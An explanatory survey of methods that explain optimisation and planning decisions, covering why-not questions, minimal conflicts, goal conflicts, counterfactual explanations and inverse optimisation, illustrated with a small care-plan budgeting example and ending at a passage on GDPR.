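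The tool begins with simple checks. If Carlotta has skill level 1 and the task requires level 2, it reports this and stops. Otherwise it tries to fit the task into the employee's day. For Ellen, it reports that she would finish task 27 at 4:37 p.m. at the earliest, but the task isn't available after 3 p.m.

Some questions leave the task's position open, so the tool tries several. If the task fits in none of them, the tool describes the attempt that misses by the fewest minutes. This gives the planner a concrete reason, but doesn't show that the other attempts also fail. If the task fits, the tool compares the two schedules by total working time, then by travelling time if the working times are equal.

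The researchers tested the tool on 96 schedules, the largest with 80 employees and more than 2,000 tasks in the data. Most answers took less than 0.3 seconds when the employee's other tasks stayed in the same order. When the tool could rearrange the whole day, it failed to finish within 15 seconds on 9 to 30 per cent of questions, depending on the template.

The tool is fast because it usually changes only one employee's day, but this means it can miss options that involve other employees. For example, Task 27 might fit if Ellen gave another task to a colleague, but the tool doesn't check. In the care plan, too, the answer depends on what is allowed to change. If home care has to stay at 8 hours, 8 hours of physiotherapy would bring the total to £480 and 16 staff hours, which is impossible, whereas the same request loses only 4 points if home care can change.

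### One question, several constraints

Users rarely say what the tool may change to give them what they want, so the same question can lead to different constraints and different answers. For example, if the question about Tom and the pallet means that he may load it at any time, the answer is a plan that takes 23.5 minutes. But the user may mean that Tom should load it when he first arrives, instead of getting the shelf ready. For this reading, Krarup and colleagues keep the original plan up to that moment, make Tom load the pallet, and plan again from there. The goal then cannot be reached, because no shelf is ready and both robots are carrying pallets, so neither can prepare one.

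Both answers are correct, but a user who saw only the second might conclude that Tom could never carry that pallet.

A solver may satisfy a constraint in a way the user didn't intend. Suppose she asks why Jerry doesn't unload the second pallet between minutes 11 and 13. If the tool forbids him from unloading it at any other time, the solver finds a plan in which Jerry never unloads it and Tom delivers it. If the tool instead requires Jerry to unload it then, no plan exists.

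Requiring an action can produce a plan in which the action serves no purpose. When the researchers required Tom to prepare an extra shelf, he prepared it but nobody used it. They then added a condition that the action must contribute to the goal. In the new plan, Tom put a pallet on that shelf and immediately picked it up again, which met the condition but made the plan 9 minutes longer than the original.

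In the care plan, "Why not more physiotherapy?" causes a different problem. If any increase counts, the tool can add one minute and report a tiny loss, which is true but doesn't help a user who wants another session. For an extra hour, the loss is 2 points, so the tool has to ask how much more she wants.

A tool can reduce these misunderstandings by showing the constraint in plain words next to the answer, including what it kept fixed. For example, it could write "8 hours of physiotherapy, with home care free to change". The daughter can then check whether the tool answered the question she meant to ask.

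### When the solver stops early

The 4-point loss in the care plan is exact because the solver finds the best plan both times. On larger problems, solvers often stop before proving that their plan is the best. Many track an upper limit on the best possible score and stop when their current plan is within a set distance of it, called the tolerance.

Suppose a care agency's tool plans care for hundreds of clients and stops once it has proved that no plan can beat its own by more than 100 points. Its original plan scores 10,000. A family asks for a different carer, and the new plan scores 9,960. The tool might report that the request lowers the score by 40 points, but the true reduction could be anything from 0 to 140, because the best possible score could be as high as 10,100 without the request and 10,060 with it. The tool should report that the difference is too small for it to measure, or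 solve both versions again with a smaller tolerance, though that takes longer and the family may be waiting.

The new plan can also score higher than the original. This proves that the original wasn't the best, because every plan that satisfies the extra constraint also satisfies the original rules. This happened in experiments by Krarup and colleagues, even though their questions were random. The most improved plan took about a third less time than the original.

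The scheduling tool built by Lerouge and colleagues can tell a planner that her suggestion is possible and improves the schedule, because its method finds good solutions without guaranteeing the best. Any tool that finds a better plan while answering a user's question should offer that plan rather than justify the original. It should also search again from the new plan, this time without the user's request as a constraint, because an even better plan may not include what the user asked for.

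## How does a tool name the rules that stand in the way of an alternative?

When no plan satisfies a user's request, a solver normally reports that the model is infeasible. This is enough for the care plan, because a user who asks for 10 hours of physiotherapy can read the rules and see that the cap is 8. But a hospital rota can have thousands of rules, and the few that block a request could be anywhere among them.

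To find the rules that block an alternative, a tool searches for a minimal conflict, which is a set of requirements that can't all hold, but can if you drop any one of them. The second half of the definition keeps out irrelevant rules. For example, the request for 10 hours and the cap form a minimal conflict, but adding the staff limit would make the set no longer minimal, because the request and the cap conflict without it. Specialists in mathematical optimisation call a minimal conflict an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), and those in constraint programming call it a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS).

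### Taking out one rule at a time

The simplest method is the deletion filter, which Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991:

1. Start with the user's request and all the rules.
2. Take out one requirement and check whether any plan satisfies the rest.
3. If no plan does, leave the requirement out. If some plan does, put it back.
4. Move on to the next requirement, until you have tested each one once.

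Suppose the daughter asks, "Why not 11 hours of physiotherapy?" and the tool tests the cap first.

| Requirement taken out | Can a plan satisfy the rest? | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy cap | No, 11 hours cost £440 | Leaves it out |
| Budget | Yes, with 11 hours of physiotherapy and no home care | Puts it back |
| Staff hours | No, the cost is still £440 | Leaves it out |
| Physiotherapy not negative | No, for the same reason | Leaves it out |
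| Home care not negative | Yes, because −2 hours of home care would cut the cost to £400 | Puts it back |
| Request for 11 hours | Yes | Puts it back |

The tool is left with the request, the budget and the rule that home care can't be negative. No plan can satisfy all three, because the tool only removed a requirement when the rest were still impossible to satisfy together. Each of the three is also necessary for the conflict. When the tool tested leaving one out, it found a plan that met the remaining requirements, and that plan still works because the tool has only removed requirements since then.

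If the tool tests the budget first, it gets a different answer. The cap rules out 11 hours even without the budget, so the tool leaves the budget out. It then has to keep the cap, so its answer is the request and the cap.

Both answers are correct, but either alone can mislead. A daughter who saw only the second might persuade the service to raise the cap to 11 hours, then find that the budget also rules out her request. She needs both rules changed, but a tool that reports only one conflict may lead her to think that changing one is enough.

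### Rules that nobody can change

The daughter can't change the rule that home care can't be negative, so it is odd to list it as a reason. In *Counterfactual Explanation through Constraint Relaxation*, Gupta, O'Sullivan and Quesada (2025) avoid this in a standard way, by dividing the requirements into a fixed background and those the user might give up. The tool applies the background in every test and never lists it. If the background contains the daughter's request and the two rules against negative hours, the conflicts become just "the cap" and "the budget".

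A solver may also translate the model into a form that suits it, adding variables that don't correspond to anything in the user's problem. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) argues that explanations should leave these variables out, because users don't know what they mean.

The designer can also influence which conflict the tool finds. A deletion filter tends to discard the rules it tests early, as it did with the cap. If the family can negotiate over money but not over the cap, the tool should test the cap first, so that the answer is about money. This wouldn't work for a request of 10 hours, because the cap would be the only obstacle.

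### One conflict, the smallest, or all of them

Crosscheck, the Mars rover tool, tests constraints one at a time, then in pairs and threes. This is practical for a few types of constraint, but 1,000 rules form about 166 million groups of three. A deletion filter needs only 1,000 checks. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, usually needs far fewer because it tests rules in blocks. If the request is still impossible without a block, the program discards that block after a single check. Otherwise it splits the rules into smaller blocks. To find a conflict of three rules among 1,000, QuickXplain needs about 60 checks at most.

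Each check can be a hard problem, and the solver may run out of time before it determines whether a plan exists. If that happens, the tool should put the rule back. The rules in the final set will still conflict, but some of them may not be needed to cause the conflict.

A minimal conflict isn't necessarily the smallest one. For 11 hours of physiotherapy, one conflict has three requirements and the other has two. In *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025), Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues tested whether the smallest is worth searching for. They generated thousands of why-not questions about project schedules and auctions, and compared a program that guarantees the smallest conflict with CPLEX, a commercial solver that quickly finds a minimal one. The two conflicts were the same size for about 70 per cent of questions,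 and the smallest conflict had over two fewer rules than CPLEX's for only 7 per cent. Finding the smallest took 40,000 times as long on average.

That is a good argument for using the solver's own conflict, but even the smallest conflict can leave out an obstacle. When the request is for 11 hours of physiotherapy, the smallest conflict contains only the request and the cap, although the budget is also an obstacle.

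Programs such as MARCO can list every minimal conflict, but there may be far too many. If a van has room for 10 parcels and a customer wants it to carry 20 of the same size, any 11 of the parcels form a minimal conflict, which makes 167,960 conflicts. One sentence about the van's capacity would explain the problem much better.

A complete list of minimal conflicts is useful for working out repairs. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) defines a minimal correction set as a set of requirements that you can drop to make the rest possible, where keeping any one of them would leave a conflict. Such a set has to include at least one requirement from every minimal conflict. When the daughter asks for 11 hours of physiotherapy, she can either withdraw her request or have the service lift both the cap and the budget.

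A tool can find a repair without listing every conflict. It finds one conflict, lifts a rule in it that the user is willing to change, and checks again, repeating these steps until the request becomes possible. In the care plan, this takes two rounds. The repair may include more changes than necessary, but it will work.

### When the alternative is possible but worse

Eight hours of physiotherapy break no rule, so at first there is no conflict to find. Lera-Leri and colleagues create one by requiring the new plan to be at least as good as the chosen one. The tool then looks for a plan that satisfies:

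- all the original rules
- the user's request, y = 8
- a score of at least 88, or 5x + 8y ≥ 88

Eight hours of physiotherapy give 64 points, so home care has to provide the other 24, which takes 4.8 hours. After paying for the physiotherapy, the family can afford only 4 hours of home care. The minimal conflict consists of the request, the 88-point requirement and the budget, so the budget is the reason the request can't be met.

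This is more specific than the list of active constraints, which also includes the staff limit. That limit doesn't affect this answer, but it would if the daughter asked for 5 hours of physiotherapy instead. Reaching 88 points would then take 9.6 hours of home care. The budget would cover that, but only 9 staff hours remain.

If some plan satisfies all the requirements, they do not conflict, and the tool should report that the user's alternative is as good as its own.

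In the follow-up paper, *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) use the conflict to decide which kind of answer to give. They treat the request as possible but worse if the conflict includes the score requirement, and as impossible otherwise.

This can go wrong when there is more than one conflict. Ten hours of physiotherapy conflict with the cap, and also with the combination of the budget and the 88 points, because they use the whole £400 and earn only 80. A tool that found only the second conflict would report that the daughter could have 10 hours at a lower score, although the cap forbids it. A deletion filter avoids this mistake if it tests the score requirement first. The cap still rules out 10 hours when the score requirement is removed, so the filter discards that requirement.

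The method's speed depends on the problem. For project schedules, the median time to find a conflict was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem. Auctions were harder, and for one type with 100 or 200 bids, finding a conflict took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as solving the problem.

Lera-Leri and colleagues present their method as an improvement on tools that add the user's request to the problem and solve it again. But they compare its speed only with that of solving the original problem, not the version with the request added.

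They also leave out how much worse the alternative is, on the grounds that people prefer causes to numbers in an explanation. But a family deciding whether to press for 8 hours would probably want to know how much worse that alternative is, as well as the reason.

### Why a course can't move to semester 4

A conflict is harder to read when it contains more rules. Lera-Leri and colleagues give an example from a computing degree at Western Sydney University, where a tool chooses courses to suit the job a student wants. The degree has six semesters, starting in autumn. For a future software engineer, the tool puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it isn't in semester 4.

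The conflict contains the request and eight rules. Programming Fundamentals has to come before both Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming, and neither of those runs in autumn. If the student takes Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, and can take it only once, they can't take either follow-up course until semester 6. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, requires one of the two follow-up courses, and doesn't run in spring. No autumn semester remains after semester 6, so the student can't take it.

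The tool draws the eight rules as a graph, which the researchers call a graph of reasons, because a plain list wouldn't show these connections. Each rule is a point labelled with a short sentence, and a line joins two rules if they share a decision variable. The rule that Programming Techniques doesn't run in autumn links to the request indirectly, through the rule that Programming Fundamentals comes first and then the rule against taking that course twice.

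The graph of a minimal conflict is always connected. If it had separate pieces, they would share no variables. Each piece could be satisfied on its own, because removing any part of a minimal conflict makes the rest satisfiable. Combining those solutions would satisfy every rule, so there would be no conflict.

The lines show which rules concern the same decisions, but not the order of the argument, so Lera-Leri and colleagues use a language model to turn the graph into an explanation like the one above. They have not yet tested the explanations with students.

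The eight rules leave out one important reason, the six-semester limit. With a seventh semester, the student could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, Programming Techniques in semester 6 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 7. The limit doesn't appear in the conflict because the model has no variables for a seventh semester, so the tool has no rule to take out. A student willing to study longer wouldn't learn from the list that this could help. Designers who want a tool to name such a limit have to write it as a rule.

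### Wishes that can't all come true

People who plan a project often start with more wishes than they can fulfil, and want to know which ones conflict. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) describes scientists who want six images and soil samples from a Mars rover with limited energy. Photographing an area of ice leaves too little energy to drive to a rock and sample the soil there. These two wishes form a minimal conflict, which planning researchers call a minimal unsolvable goal subset (MUGS). The example has ten such conflicts, each with two or three wishes.

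Suppose the current plan includes the soil sample from the rock, and a scientist asks why it doesn't include the photograph of the ice. The tool's answer is that including the photograph would mean forgoing the soil sample. If the plan had included the photograph instead, the same conflict would explain why the soil sample was left out.

Because each conflict can answer several questions, the tool can find them all before the user starts and then reply immediately. Every check is a planning problem, so this preparation can take a long time. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) built three small planning tasks for a user experiment. Planning a family's afternoon involved 13 wishes and 25 conflicts, a delivery task had 15 wishes and 37 conflicts, and a rover task had 14 wishes and 102 conflicts. If a user adds a wish, the tool has to look for new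 conflicts. The tool can instead compute only the conflicts needed to answer each question when the user asks it, but then the user has to wait.

The family in the care plan might have four wishes:

- at least 9 hours of home care
- at least 5 hours of physiotherapy
- at least 7 hours of physiotherapy
- at least £40 left over

There are two minimal conflicts. Nine hours of home care and 7 of physiotherapy would need 16 staff hours and £460. Nine hours of home care with 5 of physiotherapy is possible but costs £380, which conflicts with leaving £40.

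A selection of wishes is achievable if and only if it contains no complete minimal conflict, though it may contain part of one. For example, 9 hours of home care and £40 left over are achievable together, even though both belong to the second conflict. The selection must avoid every conflict, so someone who wants all four wishes and gives up only the 7 hours of physiotherapy still has the whole second conflict.

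### Three situations in the dialogue

In Eifler and colleagues' tool, the user selects the wishes that the next plan must satisfy, looks at the plan, asks about it and then changes the selection. Three situations can arise.

**The wish conflicts with the selection.** The daughter selects 9 hours of home care and 5 of physiotherapy, and asks why the plan doesn't leave £40. The tool answers that she would have to give up one of the two wishes she selected. In the family-afternoon task, a parent who asks to go shopping before sports learns that the child would then miss music school.

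**The wish is possible.** The daughter selects only the 5 hours of physiotherapy, and the tool proposes a plan that costs the full £400. When she asks why the plan doesn't leave £40, the tool answers that it can. The first plan didn't because she hadn't selected that wish, and the tool doesn't assume that fulfilling more wishes is always better.

If the daughter selects 9 hours of home care and 7 of physiotherapy, the tool can't produce a plan and names these two wishes as the reason. If her selection contains several conflicts, the tool lists them all, because she has to resolve every one.

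Eifler also covers a wish that is impossible even on its own, such as 11 hours of physiotherapy. Giving up other wishes wouldn't help, so the tool should report that the wish is impossible instead of suggesting a trade.

*IPEXCO* (2025), by Eifler and Fouilhé, describes the current version of this approach, a web platform of the same name. Users can add wishes as they go, choose questions from a menu or type them to a language model, and see both the conflicts and the minimal correction sets. In one sample conversation, a family's selected wishes contain three conflicts, all of which include taking groceries to the grandmother's house. The user asks whether dropping that wish would resolve them all, and the system confirms that it would.

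The system needs all the conflicts to give this answer, because with only one it couldn't have identified the groceries as the common problem. The list also shows that the family could keep the groceries by giving up two other wishes, to take a friend to the sports centre and to shop before the parent's sports session. A user who values the grandmother's groceries most would want to see that option too.

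To find which rules make wishes conflict, a tool can treat the wishes as fixed and search for every minimal set of rules that prevents them from being met together. In the care plan, the staff limit and the budget each prevent, on their own, combining 9 hours of home care with 7 of physiotherapy. The full search would name both limits, whereas a single run of the deletion filter would name only one.

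### How short should an explanation be?

In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest explanation that still justifies a choice. They study problems such as arranging meetings, where each person's program stores that person's preferences and the programs exchange messages to choose a schedule. Each preference adds a penalty, and the programs search for a schedule with a low total.

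To explain why an alternative is worse, their method lists its costs from largest to smallest and stops once their total reaches the cost of the original choice. In one example, the original choice costs 2 and the alternative costs 5, split into 3 and 2. The 3 alone is more than the original cost, so the explanation leaves out the alternative's other cost. This is valid as long as no cost is negative, but it makes the alternative look better than it is. The reader learns only that the alternative costs at least 1 more, when it actually costs 3 more.

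The researchers recruited 130 people online and showed them a schedule for two meetings, with two explanations of why it was better than an alternative. One explanation used two preferences. The other used three for half the participants and four for the rest. After the researchers excluded three people who failed the attention checks, 64 per cent of those who compared two preferences with three found the shorter explanation easier to understand, as did 81 per cent of those who compared two with four.

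The study shows that people prefer short explanations, at least for a simple schedule, but not that they understand them better. The researchers asked which explanation seemed easier. They didn't test what participants had understood, or whether the shorter explanation helped anyone notice a bad schedule.

How much a tool should show depends on what the user wants to do. One minimal conflict is enough to prove that a request is impossible, but someone who wants to make the request possible needs to know about every obstacle. A tool that shows only one conflict can at least run one extra check to see whether lifting the rule it names would be enough. If someone requests 11 hours of physiotherapy, the tool could report that the cap is in the way and add a sentence saying that raising it wouldn't be enough.

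### What a conflict leaves open

A minimal conflict doesn't show whether the rules in it are right. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which uses conflicts to help language models correct the rules they write, distinguishes conflicts where a rule misstates the problem from conflicts where all the rules are accurate and the problem has no solution. Both kinds are calculated the same way. A short list of rules makes an error easier to find, but only for someone who knows what the rules should be.

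A conflict also doesn't show which rule to change, or by how much. Gupta and colleagues point out that advice to drop a constraint may not be very informative. In their example, a lecturer who can't teach on Fridays asks for a Monday slot. Learning that the course can move to Monday if another course moves to Tuesday is more useful than learning that some rule must be dropped.

The size of the change is especially easy to misjudge when the conflict includes a score. A plan with 8 hours of physiotherapy can't reach 88 points because of the budget. Another £16 would remove that conflict by paying for the missing 0.8 hours of home care, but the tool still wouldn't choose 8 hours of physiotherapy. Its best plan for £416 has 7.2 hours of home care and 6.8 of physiotherapy, and scores 90.4.

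## What would have to change for the alternative to be chosen?

Suppose the daughter accepts that 8 hours of physiotherapy would lower the plan's score by 4 points, and asks what would have to change for the tool to choose 8 hours. The tool looks for a change in the inputs, such as the budget, the limits or the scores, that would lead the solver to choose 8 hours without being forced to. For a why-not question, by contrast, it keeps those inputs fixed and imposes a different plan.

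Researchers call the answer to this question a counterfactual explanation. The idea comes from work on learned classifiers, where a rejected loan applicant might be told that they would have got the loan if their salary were €1,500 higher. Almost any plan becomes the best one if the inputs change enough, so the tool looks for the smallest change that would make the alternative the best plan.

The question is also useful to experts who suspect a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) considers users whose model of a power system produces a result they didn't expect. They can identify which inputs to check by finding the smallest change that would have produced the expected result.

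### Working backwards from a plan

Inverse optimisation starts with a plan and finds the smallest change in the scores that would make it the best one, whereas ordinary optimisation finds the best plan for a given set of scores. If an hour of physiotherapy scores p, the plan with 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy is worth 20 + 8p, and the current plan, with 8 and 6, is worth 40 + 6p. The two plans are equal in value when p is 10, so the score for physiotherapy has to rise from 8 to 10.

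Users often name one feature of a plan rather than a whole plan. Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, extend inverse optimisation to cover this. Their method looks for the inputs closest to the present ones for which

best score with the user's request = best score without it

For 8 hours of physiotherapy, the two sides are currently 84 and 88.

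The first case is a tool that selects which people receive a service, where only the questioner's own score can change. Suppose the best selection scores 500 and the best one that includes the questioner, Mr Shah, scores 488. His score would have to rise by 12, because each point he gains adds a point to every selection that includes him and nothing to the others. Calculating this takes only one extra run of the solver.

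Finding the required change is harder for hours, because both plans include some physiotherapy. Raising its score by 1 adds 8 points to one plan and 6 to the other, which narrows the 4-point gap by only 2 points. For such quantities, the method tries a series of values, halving the remaining range each time.

In *Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming*, Korikov and Beck (2021) handle questions about several decisions at once. In their example, a manufacturer asks why order A won't arrive in two days and order B in five. The tool first finds the best schedule with those two dates, then works out which priorities for A and B would make that schedule the best overall. It only has to find the schedule once, because the priorities of A and B add the same amount to every schedule with those dates. The answer might be to pay $50 to raise A from level 1 to level 3, and $30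 to raise B from level 1 to level 4.

To find the priorities, the tool builds a list of rival plans. It proposes the smallest change that makes the wanted plan at least as good as every rival on the list, then runs the solver with the new scores. If the solver finds a plan that beats the wanted one, the tool adds it to the list and tries again. In the care plan, the first proposal is no change, and the solver returns 8 and 6. The second proposal sets the score for physiotherapy to 10. No plan then beats 4 and 8, so the tool stops.

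These methods change only the scores, but a family is more likely to ask about the budget. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) also lets the limits change, along with numbers inside the rules, such as prices. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) does the same for models with whole-number choices.

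### Weak, strong and relative explanations

Two plans can tie for best, and a plan can be good enough without being the best. Kurtz and colleagues therefore define three kinds of counterfactual explanation:

- After a weak one, at least one best plan has the property the user wants.
- After a strong one, every best plan has it.
- After a relative one, some permitted plan has it and scores at least α times the old best score, where α is a number the user or the operator chooses.

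They write the third definition for costs, so in their version the new plan may cost at most α times the old one.

Raising the physiotherapy score to 10 gives a weak explanation. The 8-and-6 plan then ties with the 4-and-8 plan, as does every plan on the line between them. The solver may return any of these, so a family promised 8 hours of physiotherapy could still get 6. Any score above 10 gives a strong explanation, because the 4-and-8 plan is then the only best one. But there is no smallest strong change, since 10.1 works, 10.01 works, and so on. A tool therefore has to set a smallest step; if scores must be whole numbers, for example, the smallest strong change is to 11.

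A budget of £440 is both weak and strong, because the only best plan at that budget has 6 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy. That plan meets a request for 8 hours of physiotherapy, but not a request for exactly 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy. No budget makes the plan with 4 hours of home care the best, because any budget that covers its £400 cost also covers a better plan.

A budget of £416 gives a relative explanation with α set to 1, because it allows 8 hours of physiotherapy at the present score of 88 points, although the solver would still choose a different plan. The family can then argue that, with £16 more, the agency could give them 8 hours without going below the score it has already accepted. If the agency accepted 95 per cent of the present score, or 83.6 points, it wouldn't need extra money, because the plan with 4 and 8 already scores 84.

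Relative explanations make less sense when the scores themselves change, because matching the old best score means little once a point stands for something else. At 8.5 points an hour for physiotherapy, the plan with 4 and 8 hours is worth 88, which matches the old best score, but the plan with 8 and 6 hours is now worth 91.

The answers can differ widely. Kurtz and colleagues give an example using a small version of a model that the World Food Programme uses to choose the cheapest food basket that meets people's nutritional needs. The best basket is 1,750 grams of wheat from Supplier 1. Supplier 2 asks which price changes would lead the programme to buy at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice from her.

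The weak answer is to cut her price for beans by about 90 per cent and for rice by about 94 per cent. This only produces a tie, and when the researchers ran the solver with the new prices, it still bought all the wheat from Supplier 1. The relative answer leaves her beans and rice prices alone and cuts her wheat price from 500 to about 29. The programme could then add her beans and rice without spending more than before, but the cheapest basket would include her wheat but not her beans or rice. The researchers searched for a strong answer for two hours without finding one.

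### The smallest change may not help

Lowering the home care score from 5 to 4 also produces a tie, and it is a smaller change than raising the physiotherapy score by 2 points. An hour of physiotherapy costs as much as two hours of home care, so the plan of 4 and 8 hours ties for best as soon as physiotherapy earns twice as many points per hour as home care. A tool that reported only the smallest change would tell the family that home care should matter less.

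Cutting the staff hours from 14 to 12 also makes 4 and 8 the best plan. The daughter would get the plan she asked about, but only because the agency had withdrawn the hours that made a better one possible. None of the three definitions rules this out. Whether losing 2 staff hours is a smaller change than gaining £40 depends on how the designer compares an hour with a pound.

The same thing happens in an example from Engelhardt and colleagues. The solver has to choose from ten items so that their total weight is at least 2,358 and their cost is as low as possible. It picks three items that weigh 2,401 and cost 2,701. The researchers then ask what would bring a particular fourth item into the solution. The answer is to reduce the combined weight of the three chosen items by 44 units, which leaves them one unit short of the target. The new best selection costs 2,799. The fourth item's own weight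 and cost stay the same, so the answer doesn't show what was wrong with it.

Designers can prevent such answers by stating which inputs may change and in which direction. If the care tool may only raise the budget, it returns £440.

### Why these answers are slow to compute

To test whether a change works, the tool has to find the best plan after the change, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. In a linear model, shadow prices simplify this. A permitted plan is the best one if there are prices at which the limits are together worth exactly the plan's score, and no activity scores more than the value of the resources it uses. For the current plan, £400 at 0.15 points per pound and 14 staff hours at 2 points per hour come to 88 points, which is the plan's score. The tool can add this test to its search as equations and inequalities. But if the budget can change too, the test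 multiplies an unknown budget by an unknown price, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

The changes that work may also be far apart. Suppose the agency asks which home care score would bring the plan's cost below £350. At a score of 8, the plan with 14 hours of home care ties for best and costs £280. At a score of 0, the plan with only 8 hours of physiotherapy ties for best and costs £320. Every score in between gives a plan costing £400. A search that moved down from the present score of 5 would find 0 and miss 8, which is nearer.

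Relative explanations avoid the inner problem because the tool only needs to find one permitted plan that scores well enough. In a fuller food model with five suppliers, Kurtz and colleagues found relative explanations for price changes in 0.2 seconds or less, but needed 5 to 60 seconds for weak ones. When suppliers could also change the nutrients in their products, every search for a weak explanation hit the one-hour limit. The results for strong explanations were too unstable to report.

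The researchers then tested relative explanations on a standard library of linear models. For the largest group, with up to 22,275 variables, an explanation took about 5 seconds on average, compared with 17 seconds to solve the original model. Between 35 and 55 per cent of the questions in that group had no answer within the permitted changes. The fast method measures the size of a change by multiplying it by how much of the activity the new plan contains, so even doubling the price of something counts as a small change if the new plan barely uses it.

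When choices must be whole numbers, the tool can no longer rely on shadow prices and has to rule out every better plan some other way. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that finding a weak or strong explanation is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if only one rule can change and every choice is yes or no. This complexity class is one level above that of the problems rota and routing tools usually solve. As far as anyone knows, even a computer that could find the best rota instantly would have no quick way to answer all such questions.

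One method looks for the smallest change that would lead to the alternative being chosen. It was tested on 960 questions about selecting from 10 to 40 items, in which the items' weights could change by up to 5 per cent. It found the smallest change for 668 questions, proved that no such change existed for 250, and ran out of time after ten hours on the other 42. Even the largest questions had only 40 yes-or-no choices, whereas a week's rota for twenty nurses has 420.

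Where a change could have led the solver to choose the alternative, it averaged only a quarter of one per cent of the weights. If operators know their inputs only to the nearest per cent, the solver could easily have made the other choice.

Larger problems are manageable when little can change. The researchers also looked for changes that would remove a given stop from the best route through networks of 45 to 262 points. They found an answer for 22 of 44 networks, in 15 seconds on average, although in 5 of the 22 an equally good route without the stop already existed. When only one limit can change, a tool can try values starting with those closest to the current one, solving the model with and without the request each time. In the care plan, raising the budget in steps of £10 reaches £440 on the fourth try.

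### Loosening a rule instead of dropping it

The daughter can learn from a minimal conflict that the cap and the budget each rule out 11 hours of physiotherapy, but not how much each would have to rise. The cap would have to rise to 11 hours and the budget to £440, which would leave nothing for home care.

Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, propose a way to find how far requirements would have to be loosened. The designer lists versions of each requirement, from the original down to no requirement at all. The tool starts with every requirement dropped and tightens them one at a time, as far as it can without making the problem impossible to solve.

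In their example, someone wants a Lenovo laptop with a screen of at least 15 inches, at least 512 MB of memory and 10 hours of battery life. The only match costs $2,616.99, so she asks why she can't have one for $2,000 or less. The tool restores the brand, screen size and memory requirements in full, but can then restore only 2.2 hours of battery life. It shows her that she can stay within $2,000 if she accepts the shorter battery life.

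She might well prefer another Lenovo in the list, which has a 14-inch screen, runs for 4.5 hours and costs $1,899. The tool misses it because it deals with screen size before battery life and so never tries a screen an inch smaller. The researchers acknowledge that this laptop is arguably closer to the original recommendation. They describe their findings as preliminary and hadn't yet tested the explanations with users. A designer who uses this method should at least let users choose the order in which the tool handles the features, because the one it tightens last is most likely to end up worse.

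### When a learned model supplies the scores

Many tools compute their scores instead of having people write them by hand. For example, a learned model might use a person's age, walking speed and recent falls to predict how much an hour of physiotherapy would help, and pass its prediction to the optimiser. The family then needs to know what would have to be different in the mother's record for the model to predict 10, because it is little use to tell them only that the score would have to be 10.

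*CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question. Its main example uses maps from the computer game Warcraft. A neural network predicts from a picture of the terrain how difficult each area is to cross, and an optimiser then finds the easiest route from one corner to the other. The aim is to find how the map would have to change for a different route to be the easiest.

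Simply searching for the smallest change to the map that alters the route produces a useless answer. The colours change so slightly that the researchers had to magnify the difference ten times to show it. This change reveals a weakness in the neural network rather than a reason for the route.

CF-OPT therefore uses a second pair of networks, which learn to compress a map into 64 numbers and rebuild it. The method searches over those numbers instead of the colours and penalises combinations that would be unusual for real maps, so a change has to look like different terrain. To check the results, the researchers compress and rebuild each altered map and measure whether its route is still good, because changes that people can't see tend to disappear when the map is rebuilt. They rely on measures like this rather than on people's judgement of the maps.

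The method can also find what change would make the present choice worse than the best one by a given percentage, even if the user names no alternative. This would let an operator check how robust a choice is. For now, the method needs inputs that vary smoothly, so it couldn't handle a yes-or-no fact such as whether the mother lives alone.

### Who can act on the answer

The daughter's question has several correct answers, and most of them are of no use to her.

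| Change | Best plan (home care, physiotherapy) | Who could make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy score from 8 to 10 | 8 and 6 ties with 4 and 8 | The tool's operator |
| Home care score from 5 to 4 | 8 and 6 ties with 4 and 8 | The tool's operator |
| Budget from £400 to £440 | 6 and 8 | Whoever funds the care, or the family |
| Physiotherapy price from £40 to £35 an hour | 6 and 8 | The physiotherapy provider |
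| Staff hours from 14 to 12 | 4 and 8 | The care agency |

Only the operator can act on a change of score, by reconsidering what the tool is trying to achieve. The family can still use it to argue that the operator has undervalued physiotherapy. A change of price might interest a provider who wants more work. Kurtz and colleagues suggest that rejected suppliers could learn how far to lower their prices, and they see such answers as a basis for negotiation.

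Korikov and colleagues restrict their answers to the questioner's own data, because other people's data would be no use to the questioner and might be private. In their example, a patient with an urgency level of 3 gets an appointment in three months, and learns that at level 5 it would have been next month. Patients can use this answer to check whether level 3 is correct and challenge it if it isn't, though they can't change how urgent their condition is and shouldn't exaggerate it.

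Such an answer also assumes that everyone else's data stays the same. If twenty patients learn that level 5 would get them an appointment next month, and their doctors then raise them all to level 5, most will still have to wait.

Sometimes the right response is to change the model. Kurtz and colleagues recall that when Netherlands Railways planned its 2006 timetable with optimisation software, staff objected that the first schedules made every working day much the same. The company added variety to the software's objectives and explained the new schedules better, and the staff accepted them. Because the company did both, we can't tell how much the explanation helped.

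### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes about them without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

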